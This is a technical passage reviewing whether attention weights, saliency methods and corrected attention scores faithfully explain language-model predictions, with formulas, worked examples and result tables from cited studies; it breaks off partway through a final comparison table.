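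The design is good because it checks that attention moved before measuring the effects. But the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The paper confirms the shift only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. It's also unclear whether the experiment measured the models' behaviour. It reports effects as changes in "degradation", which the paper's formula calculates by comparing the average attention weight at one distance with the average at five tokens. The description of the experiment includes no other outcome. If the paper used that formula, the results show how attention responded to a change in attention, not whether the models' predictions improved.

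A second experiment measured behaviour. The models read four statements with invented names, and Dangal and Shakya checked whether the right name ranked above the three others. When the relevant statement was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention at that distance had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The model whose attention faded more therefore did worse, as one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya present the result as the opposite of the effect fading attention should have. Two models are too few to establish a link in either direction, but the comparison doesn't count against one.

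Both models also did better as the statement moved further away, even though attention kept falling. That is a better argument against using average attention to measure memory, but the distance between the statements also changed, which could explain the improvement.

The correlation values from 2019 are of little use for current models, and the claim that attention can be rearranged without consequences looks wrong for transformers in general. The warning against reading a large weight as a reason applies even more strongly to transformers, because they mix information from different words in every layer and have thousands of heads to choose from. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test is still useful because it takes little compute and applies to any model small enough to retrain. Anyone who suspects that one word decided an output can use the heatmap to choose which attention paths to block,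 then see whether the output changes.

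## Are saliency scores more faithful than attention weights?

Saliency scores should in principle be more faithful than attention weights, because they trace a word's effect to a chosen output, but in practice their faithfulness depends on the method. When researchers know which words a model used, some saliency methods find them almost every time and others do little better than chance. The methods' ranking also changes with the model, the task and apparently minor settings. Few studies compare raw attention and saliency directly, and in those that do, saliency scores better on some measures but not on others.

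### The case for switching to saliency

According to Bastings and Filippova, both sides of the attention debate wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, but they overlooked that saliency methods already existed for that purpose.

Bastings and Filippova consider it "impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention" when the goal is to find the words that mattered to one prediction and the user is a developer of the model. Developers need faithful explanations because they want to understand and fix the model, so a convincing heatmap that hides a fault is no use to them.

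Their main reason is that saliency methods usually cover the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes only one step in the middle. They also found it odd that researchers tested attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients enough for that could use them as the explanation. Convenience doesn't justify choosing attention either, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

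Attention may still be useful for a different user or goal. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment in which people finished a task faster with highlights from attention trained with supervision than with highlights from random or ordinary attention. They also consider the role of attention inside a model a legitimate research topic.

They did not recommend any particular saliency method, and they conceded that some are unreliable and that a list of word scores explains very little about a deep network. Their argument therefore shows that saliency methods address the right question, but not that they answer it correctly. Covering the whole path doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the flat-curve example that motivated integrated gradients, the gradient covers the whole path but is still zero for the only input that mattered.

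### What a gradient contains that an attention weight lacks

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) compared the two kinds of explanation mathematically. They used a transformer simple enough to analyse, with one layer of several attention heads and no feed-forward network. The query comes from a classification token. A linear layer turns each head's weighted sum into a number, and the model classifies a review as positive if the average of these numbers is above zero.

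With a single head, the model works like the classifier in the earlier example "The film was dull". Each word t has a push uₜ, and the score is S = Σ αₜuₜ. If eₜ is the word's embedding and sₜ its attention score before the softmax, the gradient is

∂S / ∂eₜ = αₜ · ∂uₜ/∂eₜ + αₜ (uₜ − S) · ∂sₜ/∂eₜ

The first term covers how a small change in the embedding changes the word's push. The second covers how it changes the attention the word gets. Extra attention raises the score only if the word's push is above the average S, and the factor αₜ(uₜ − S) also determined the effect of deleting a word in the earlier example.

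The attention weight appears in both terms, so gradients and attention weights will agree to some extent in this model. But the weight alone leaves out the value vector and the final layer, so it doesn't show whether the word counts for or against the label.

Lopardo and colleagues made the same comparison for LIME, a popular method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each word's coefficient is its saliency score. For long texts and many samples, the coefficient is approximately

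1.5 × (αₜuₜ − α′ₜu′ₜ)

where α′ and u′ are the weight and push of the placeholder in that position. If the placeholder adds nothing, the coefficient is one and a half times the word's contribution. With the numbers from "The film was dull", that makes 1.20 for "dull" and 0.045 for "The", even though "The" has more than twice the attention. If the placeholder adds about as much as the word, the coefficient is close to zero, so the choice of placeholder matters just as the baseline does for integrated gradients.

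They conclude that gradient methods and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights. The formulas show that these methods use more of the model, but that doesn't necessarily make their explanations more useful. In a model this simple, the contribution αₜuₜ can be computed exactly, so there is no need to estimate it with LIME.

Estimates are needed for deep models, but the formulas don't carry over to them. Approximation errors can build up from layer to layer, and the assumptions may fail once feed-forward networks add non-linear steps. Lopardo and colleagues warn that even the partial agreement between gradients and attention may disappear. The case against attention weights still applies, because the weights in deep models also leave out the value vectors and signs.

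### Testing an explanation by deleting words

The most common tests of faithfulness delete words and watch the output. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence after deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top words)

Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that "The plot is dull" is negative, and the explanation ranks "dull" as the most important word. Without "dull", the confidence falls to 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With "dull" alone, the confidence is 90%, so sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

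Bastings and Filippova point out that a model's confidence may fall because a damaged text, such as a review cut down to "The plot is", is unlike anything it was trained on, rather than because an important word is missing. Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion. If the test removes one word, leave-one-out will always choose the word whose removal lowers confidence most, because it has already tried removing each one.

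A gentler version of the test keeps each word with a probability equal to its saliency score. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the runs, and in the rest the tester replaces its embedding with zeros. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a serious flaw. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words, so its text stays closer to the original whether or not the method has found the right words.

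On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 17 for attention weights and 18 for integrated gradients. The random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency (higher is better in this version), ahead of integrated gradients at 0.089 and attention at 0.052. Random scores beat every standard gradient method on this test, so it is clearly measuring the wrong thing.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. For example, squaring scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 gives 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, which lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.22 without changing the order. They repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combined the results into one number. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. Each cell below gives the averages for the two models, and higher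 is better in both columns.

| Scores | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.493 and 0.461 | 0.768 and 0.507 |
| Gradient alone | 0.500 and 0.467 | 0.878 and 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 and 0.467 | 0.878 and 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 and 0.458 | 0.864 and 0.499 |
| Random | 0.427 and 0.365 | 0.779 and 0.499 |

On sufficiency, attention is within about 0.01 of the gradient methods, and all of them beat random scores. On comprehensiveness, the gradient methods are well ahead of attention in one model and slightly behind it in the other. The large lead in the first model comes entirely from the BoolQ dataset, where the numbers are several times larger than on the other four. Over those four, attention averages 0.57 in that model and the gradient methods average 0.54 to 0.55.

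These results don't support a general claim that gradients are more faithful than raw attention. They are also weak evidence that either is faithful, since the methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words.

### Planting the answer in advance

A better test would use a model whose predictions have a known basis. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such models by planting a shortcut in the training data. They added two invented tokens, #0 and #1, to some film reviews and online comments, and labelled those texts by a fixed rule. In the simplest rule, #0 means one label and #1 the other. In the second, these tokens determine the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, both tokens appear and their order determines the label.

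They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, models trained on data containing the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. The shortcut tokens must therefore have determined the predictions, and a faithful method should rank them first.

The table gives the share of shortcut tokens among the top-ranked tokens for IMDb film reviews, first for a BiLSTM and then for BERT.

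| Method | BiLSTM: one token | BiLSTM: token in context | BiLSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

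No method is best for every model and shortcut. The gradient norm is excellent for BERT, but in the BiLSTM it typically finds only one token of a two-token shortcut. Gradient times input is perfect for the simplest shortcut in the BiLSTM but poor for BERT, so a developer who tested it only on that shortcut in the BiLSTM would overestimate how well it works in general.

In BERT, the gradient norm found the decisive tokens more reliably than the contribution measures did. This complicates the earlier argument, because the gradient norm measures sensitivity, which Bastings and Filippova, who worked on both papers, had not counted as saliency.

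Settings that papers often mention only in passing also strongly affected the results. Integrated gradients found BERT's one-token shortcut in IMDb reviews 99% of the time with mask tokens as the baseline, but only 28% with padding tokens. Averaging the entries of the gradient vector instead of taking its length reduced the gradient method's score from 0.99 to 0.41, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel out.

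An invented token that determines the label by itself is probably easier to find than the faults developers usually worry about. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once and did not test attention weights. Their results show that some saliency methods can be faithful, but not that these methods are more faithful than attention weights.

### When methods disagree

Without a planted answer, a developer may have no way to choose between conflicting heatmaps. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, a film-review classifier is explained with several methods. The gradient norm gives the token "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to react to famous names could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

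Such conflicts are common, but rankings can also make them look worse than they are. Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among methods, also showed in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), as Lopardo and colleagues summarise it, that similar explanations can produce rankings that hardly correlate. Suppose two methods score the same five words like this:

- 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01
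- 0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04

Two methods can produce almost identical heatmaps of a five-word sentence, with the same dark word and four pale ones, but rank the pale words in opposite orders. Kendall's τ, the measure that Jain and Wallace used, would then be −0.2, because six of the ten pairs of words are in the opposite order. Comparing rankings can therefore exaggerate the differences between methods. Agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right either, since they can share a fault.

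One shared weakness is difficulty with redundant text. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that methods which score each part of a prompt by its own marginal effect fail when instructions repeat or passages overlap. This is the same problem as in the "dull" and "boring" example, and chatbots and search assistants often receive prompts with this kind of repetition.

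Some saliency methods also have a mathematical limit that better engineering can't remove. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, discusses a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) about methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the whole change in output, and linear, meaning the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features. According to the theorem, such methods can do no better than random guessing on some practical tasks, including identifying features a model should not rely on and advising people how to get a different decision.

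Two models with one input each illustrate the problem. In both, the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2. As the input increases from 0 to 2, model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 1.5 at an input of 1.5 and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the input's score to be 1 in both models, because both outputs end up 1 higher than at the baseline. But a slightly larger input would raise model A's output and lower model B's, so the score can't be used to decide which way to change the input.

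The scores are correct, since the input did account for a change of 1 in both models. The mistake is using a measure of contribution to answer a question about sensitivity. The theorem shows that these methods can fail in this way, not that they always do, and it applies only to methods that have both properties.

### Finding a password in a long prompt

Most of the tests so far used short texts, but people now give language models whole documents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, NeurIPS 2025) hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. Once the model had answered correctly, they measured the share of the total saliency score that fell on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question, which they call the hit ratio.

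They tested seven existing methods. The table shows six of them in LLaMA-2-7B, along with a baseline that gives every token the same score. The number in brackets is my comparison with that baseline.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% (1.5 times) | 2.3% (1.2 times) |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% (1.6 times) | 1.7% (0.9 times) |
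| TDD, which tracks the model's next-word predictions | 15.6% (2.1 times) | 3.4% (1.8 times) |
| TokenSHAP, a version of SHAP for prompts | 17.7% (2.4 times) | 5.2% (2.8 times) |
| AtMan, which manipulates attention to tokens | 19.9% (2.7 times) | 4.3% (2.3 times) |
| AT2, which combines attention weights from many heads | 21.2% (2.8 times) | 6.6% (3.5 times) |

Even with 1,000-token prompts, every method assigned more than three quarters of its total score to irrelevant text. Much of that went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". In two other models with 10,000-token prompts, irrelevant text received more than 94% of the total score under all six methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current methods can be actively misleading for long prompts.

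The gradient methods did badly, but the percentages exaggerate how much the other methods declined. The relevant parts are only about 75 tokens long, so their share of the total score shrinks as the surrounding text grows, even if each relevant token stands out just as clearly. AT2's hit ratio fell from 21.2% to 6.6%, but it rose from 2.8 to 3.5 times what equal scores would give. In Mistral-7B at 10,000 tokens, it was 7.8 times as high. A heatmap could show the password sentence clearly and still have a low hit ratio, because thousands of faint scores on other tokens add up.

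Another experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring 90% of tokens from long documents and had Qwen3-14B answer questions about the remaining text. The model was right 3.6% of the time with equal scores, 41% with the gradient norm, and 56% with AT2. So a method that looked almost random in the password test was still far better than equal scores for choosing which tokens to keep.

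The test also counts any score on the opening instructions as correct. A method that gave a large score to an attention sink at the first token would get credit for it, even though the sink is unrelated to the password.

The test doesn't include raw attention, so it can't compare it with saliency directly. But AT2 and AtMan, which both use attention, beat the two gradient methods at every length in LLaMA-2-7B. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), who developed AT2, note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that simply averaging attention over heads is unreliable. They get much better results by using deletion experiments to learn how much weight to give each head.

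### Did the model use the document or its memory?

The most direct comparison of attention and saliency concerns whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory, which users of search assistants often want to know. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) set up cases where the answer shows which source the model used. They first asked a model where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and it answered "Newport" from memory. They then gave it a false passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model then answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage.

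The study applied four explanation methods to five models of up to 7 billion parameters. The attention method used the weights of the last-layer head with the strongest link to the answer. The two saliency methods were integrated gradients and feature ablation, which replaces one token at a time with padding. The fourth method, MechLight, searches all layers for the head that does most to favour the model's answer over a rival, then displays that head's attention weights.

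One test measured how well the five highest scores in the passage predict whether the model used the passage or its memory. Another measured how high the answer word ranked, using the average of 1 divided by its rank, so first place counts as 1 and tenth place as 0.1. The results below are for a single contradicting passage. The rank figure for attention is a mean, and the others are medians.

| Method | Uncertainty about the source removed | Rank score of the answer word |
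|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | about 9% | 0.147 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |

Integrated gradients was clearly better than last-layer attention at locating the answer word, and the gap grew with two passages (0.436 versus 0.162). But it was no better at showing whether the model had used the passage at all. Feature ablation did this best, though its results varied widely between models and datasets.

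MechLight's heatmaps also consist of raw attention weights, and they located the answer word better than either saliency method did. The difference lies in the choice of head, so attention weights as such are probably not the problem. However, MechLight needs two candidate answers to compare, and in ordinary use the second may be unknown.

The comparison may also be unfair to integrated gradients. Sun and colleagues used padding as the baseline, which did very badly with BERT in the shortcut tests, and ten steps, although Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended at least 20. A better configuration might have improved the method's results here too.

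All four methods got worse as the passages got longer. When two long passages competed, the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one and the saliency methods the later one, even after the researchers swapped the passages. This is a good reason not to trust either kind of heatmap alone when a document is long and the source matters.

Sun and colleagues also ran the usual deletion tests, with different results. For a single contradicting passage, attention had the best comprehensiveness of the four methods in Qwen2.5-7B and the worst in Pythia-6.9B, on both datasets they report. Someone who tested only Qwen would have chosen attention, even though it was the worst method overall at finding the answer word.

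One could object that an explanation might describe the computation accurately without revealing the source, since a passage can affect the calculation even when the answer comes from memory. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, separates faithfulness from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they want to do. The source test partly measures utility, which may matter more to someone checking a search assistant.

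### When the model's own words are inputs

In generated text, it isn't obvious which words should receive scores, because a language model generates one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, much of the score for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive a score, "black" scores highest. Both heatmaps can be correct, but only the second shows which English word "noir" came from.

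Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes such scores should specify five things, which together make up an "attribution contract":

- the number being explained, such as a probability
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- the output in question
- how the model generates text
- which tokens can receive a score

Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the model OLMoE on 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting markers 36%. Much of the formatting markers' share went to the start marker, which is an attention sink. Switching from attention weights to saliency scores therefore doesn't get rid of attention sinks.

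A developer investigating a false statement in a summary might see that the heatmap mostly highlights the summary's own words and conclude that the source document had no influence. Nguyen calls this inference the self-attribution fallacy. The false word may follow naturally from the words just before it, while those words came from a misleading passage in the document. When Nguyen let only the prompt receive scores, nearly half of the prompt's five highest-ranked tokens changed on average.

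Saliency scores also depend on which output number is explained. Explaining a token's probability instead of its log-probability changed the ranking of prompt tokens considerably (a rank correlation of 0.47), although the two numbers always rise and fall together. One reason is that integrated gradients averages gradients over many altered inputs, and the two measures weight those inputs differently.

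Integrated gradients also lost its main mathematical guarantee in this model, which is that the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. As the method moves from the baseline to the real input, the choice of blocks changes suddenly and the output jumps, but the gradients don't include these jumps. With 200 steps, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output was 47% of that change. Keeping the choice of blocks fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

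The impossibility theorem covers only complete methods, so, as Nguyen points out, it no longer applies in this case. But losing completeness doesn't make the scores any more informative.

The scores were still useful. Deleting tokens in order of their scores lowered the model's output faster than deleting them in random order for 91% of the generated tokens tested. The completeness gap was at best weakly related to how well the scores did in this test (correlation −0.26). A developer choosing a saliency method would therefore learn more from a deletion test or a planted shortcut on their own model than from the method's mathematical properties.

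## Can attention weights be corrected into better explanations?

Corrected attention weights usually predict a model's behaviour better than raw ones, but no correction solves every problem with them. The simplest corrections combine the weights from all layers. Others include the value vectors, the effect on a chosen output, or a separate coefficient for each head. The most accurate corrections also use gradients or deletion experiments, so most of them are effectively saliency methods.

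### Following attention through the layers

In the upper layers of a transformer, each position already contains information from other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer and adding the residual path, which carries a position's old vector forward:

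A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

W is the matrix of averaged attention weights, with one row for each position that draws information. I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices of successive layers:

Rollout(l) = A(l) · Rollout(l − 1), starting from Rollout(1) = A(1)

Suppose a two-layer model reads "dull film" and classifies it from the position of "film". The weights here are invented.

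| Row | Weight on "dull" and "film" | With the residual path |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "dull" | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Layer 1, "film" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Layer 2, "dull" | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Layer 2, "film" | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.95 |

With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, the product is

[0.80 0.20; 0.05 0.95] · [0.80 0.20; 0.40 0.60] = [0.72 0.28; 0.42 0.58]

In the second row, which is for "film", the share for "dull" is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.42, although the last layer's raw weight on "dull" is only 0.10. Most of the increase comes from layer 1, where "film" took in a lot of information from "dull". Without the residual path, the share would be 0.78, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that this path carries exactly half of the information.

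Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from "film" at the top to each input word. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The two routes to "dull" carry 0.40 and 0.05, for a total of 0.45. The two routes to "film" carry 0.60 and 0.05, for a total of 0.65. These totals don't add up to 1 because the method calculates each word's maximum separately.

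Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. However, raw attention in the first layer correlated at 0.69, so choosing that layer would have worked almost as well. The improvement was small in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews. In its last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

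Both methods account for earlier layers and, roughly, for the residual path. They still ignore value vectors and feed-forward blocks, don't show whether a word makes an output more or less likely, and give the same scores whichever output is being explained. Rollout takes little computation. According to the paper's formulas, doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by about 4 for rollout and 16 for flow.

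Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods favour early words in left-to-right models, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Suppose a two-layer model reads three tokens, and every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. For the last position, rollout gives the first token a score of 0.32 and the second 0.24, even though that position attends to both equally in each layer. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each token. This bias matters for chatbots, which generally use left-to-right models and often also have an attention sink at the first token.

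### Adding the value vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector, which reduces the scores of most attention sinks. Later methods also use the vector's direction and combine the results across layers. ALTI (2022) calculates how much each position contributes to the output of the attention block, including the residual path and the rescaling step. It then aggregates these contributions much as rollout does.

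Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, developed a method called VTRACE for models that answer questions about images. Its basic score for the contribution of token i to position j in one layer is

[Σ αⱼᵢ (fᵢ · Δⱼ)]₊ / ‖Δⱼ‖

where the sum covers all heads. Here fᵢ is the head's converted value vector for token i, minus the average of such vectors for tokens of the same kind, image or text. Δⱼ is the change that all the heads together make at position j, and the ₊ sign means that negative results become zero. Leave out the subtraction and suppose that two tokens add 3 and −1 along the same direction. The total change is 2. The first token scores 3 and the second, which works against the change, scores 0.

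The method then follows contributions through the words the model generates, because an answer may depend on an image only through earlier reasoning. In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap, which ranked 164th out of 176 image patches by direct contribution but 2nd by the sum of all routes through the reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues removed this step, the method did much worse at identifying the tokens the model needed.

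The basic score corrects for the value vector and its direction, but it measures a token's share of a change in a hidden state and leaves out the feed-forward blocks. VTRACE uses the output only to set the balance between image and text scores. To do this, it masks the image, the prompt and both together, and measures how much less likely the response becomes. VTRACE took about a quarter of a second to score all the generated tokens of a response.

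### Weighting attention by its effect on the output

To explain why a model predicted one label instead of another, a score has to depend on the label. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation for this purpose. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, simplified the method by using the attention weights themselves in place of the relevance values:

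Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)₊

R ← R + Ā · R

A holds one head's attention weights, and ∇A holds the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each weight. R starts as the identity matrix and accumulates the scores layer by layer. For a classifier, the explanation is the row of R for the token from which the model computes its label.

The gradient of the final output with respect to the attention weight on position j is gᵢ · vⱼ, where vⱼ is that position's value vector and gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the head's output at position i. In the earlier example, "The film was dull", this is how much each word raises or lowers the "negative" score per unit of attention weight. Multiplying it by the weight gives the same contributions as before, 0.03, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.80, which correctly place "dull" far ahead of "The".

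The formula then changes the −0.02 for "film" to 0, so words that count against the label disappear. Because this happens before the averaging, heads with opposite effects can't cancel out. If one head's weight on a name raises the score by 0.5 and another's lowers it by 0.5, the name gets an average of 0.25 instead of 0. The method also combines layers by multiplying matrices, as rollout does, so it can't show what the feed-forward blocks do to the information from a particular word. It needs one backward pass and all the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention don't store.

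Chefer and colleagues tested the 2020 version of their method mainly on an image transformer. They covered the highest-scoring parts of each picture first and averaged the model's accuracy as they covered more of it, so a lower number means the method ranked the important parts higher. Raw last-layer attention scored 24.0, rollout scored 20.1, and their method scored 17.0, or 18.0 when applied to the last layer alone. Most of the improvement over raw attention therefore came from the gradients and relevance values, and combining the layers lowered the score by only one more point.

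On film reviews, their method agreed best with the passages that people had marked as reasons for the label, which is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) combines gradient-weighted attention with Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. A Shapley value is a player's average effect on a group's value in a cooperative game. Here the players are words, and in the simplest of the paper's games, a group's value is the sum of its words' gradient-weighted attention from the classification marker. Each word adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value equals its gradient-weighted attention. Calculating Shapley values changes the scores only in the paper's other games, which include interactions between words.

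Eggen and colleagues conclude that attention can add useful information to established explanation frameworks. They add that the resulting scores are only as faithful as the simplified game used to compute them is to the model. They also mention an earlier proof that attention flow gives Shapley values but raw attention weights cannot. That result has the same limitation, because its game concerns flow through the attention weights and not the model's predictions.

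### Relevance propagation through attention

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds the most to the raw attention weight. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation to every part of a transformer, including value vectors, feed-forward blocks and the softmax. Its scores depend on the chosen output and can be negative.

Its most unusual rule concerns the softmax. If xᵢ is the score of token i before the softmax, sᵢ is the resulting attention weight and Rᵢ is the relevance that has arrived at that weight, the relevance passed back to the score is

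xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

The scores 2, 1 and 0 from the first section have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If those weights are assigned relevances of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the rule gives the scores relevances of about 0.14, −0.10 and 0. These add up to 0.04, compared with the original 0.8, and Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a constant term that belongs to no token. They argue that the term is necessary because the softmax gives positive weights even when all the scores are zero.

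The division among the tokens is somewhat arbitrary, though. Adding 1 to all three scores doesn't change the attention weights, but the rule now passes back about 0.20, −0.19 and 0.03. A token's relevance at this step therefore depends on a number that doesn't affect the head's output.

An older variant, from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), avoids the problem by treating the attention weights as constants. That paper identified attention heads and the rescaling step as the main causes of unreliable explanations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) found that the older variant agreed better with leave-one-out scores than AttnLRP did. This is surprising because removing a word changes the attention weights, which the older variant ignores. A crude approximation of the softmax may be less accurate than holding the weights constant. However, leave-one-out has its own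 faults, especially when words are redundant.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier propagation methods for transformers also ignore position codes and so lose relevance that depends on word order. This omission also breaks the rule that the total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer.

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than existing methods on LLaMA 2, Mixtral and other models, and took about as much computation as one backward pass. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to reduce false statements about images. But the rules don't suit every model. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested combinations of rules on three models that analyse biological cells, and the best combination included the AttnLRP rule for only two of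 them.

### Learning which heads to trust

Most of the repairs so far apply one formula to every head. AT2, which did well in the password test, learns a coefficient for each head instead:

score of token i = Σ θₕ aₕᵢ

Here aₕᵢ is the attention weight that head h gives to token i, averaged over the generated words, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues blocked random halves of the input and measured how much less likely the model's response became. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 runs of the model in total, and chose the coefficients that best predicted the results.

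Once its coefficients are trained, AT2 explains a new response in less than half the time of one run of the language model and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass. In tests, it beat both averaged attention and gradients. It also matched a method that fits a new linear model to every response, which takes at least 32 runs of the language model. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so a developer may have to train them only once per model.

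The coefficients solve the problem of choosing or averaging heads. They also indirectly correct for a head's typical traits, such as short value vectors or little influence on the output. But they can't correct for differences within a head. If a head usually copies useful words but gives a large weight to an attention sink when it has nothing to copy, AT2 applies the same coefficient in both cases.

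The tests favour AT2 because it learns from the same kind of deletions whose effects they measure. But its scores were also useful outside these tests. A model gave better answers to questions that required two sources when Cohen-Wang and colleagues first used the scores to remove irrelevant passages.

### Recent comparisons

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, adapted the idea behind AT2 to models that reason about images. They removed random sets of image regions and measured how well each method predicted the order of the effects (a rank correlation). They also removed the five highest-scoring regions and measured how far the log-probability of the model's text fell. The table gives their averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and higher is better on both measures.

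| Method | Predicting removals | Fall after removing the top five | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned head weights | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores get 0.31 probably because removing more regions tends to do more damage, which any set of positive scores will predict. Averaged attention does only slightly better than random scores. The learned weights are about as accurate as AttnLRP and more than 100 times faster, after about four and a half hours of training on one GPU. The attention weights evidently contain a lot of information about what the model used, and a plain average loses most of it.

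In their September 2026 tests, Yuan and colleagues compared several corrected scores, also on a Qwen3-VL model. They removed or restored tokens in order of their scores and measured how likely the model's original response was afterward. The figures below are averages of their results over six sets of visual questions, with image and text tokens ranked together. The IFR method traces contributions through a graph of the model's components.

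| Method | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.533 | 0.290 |
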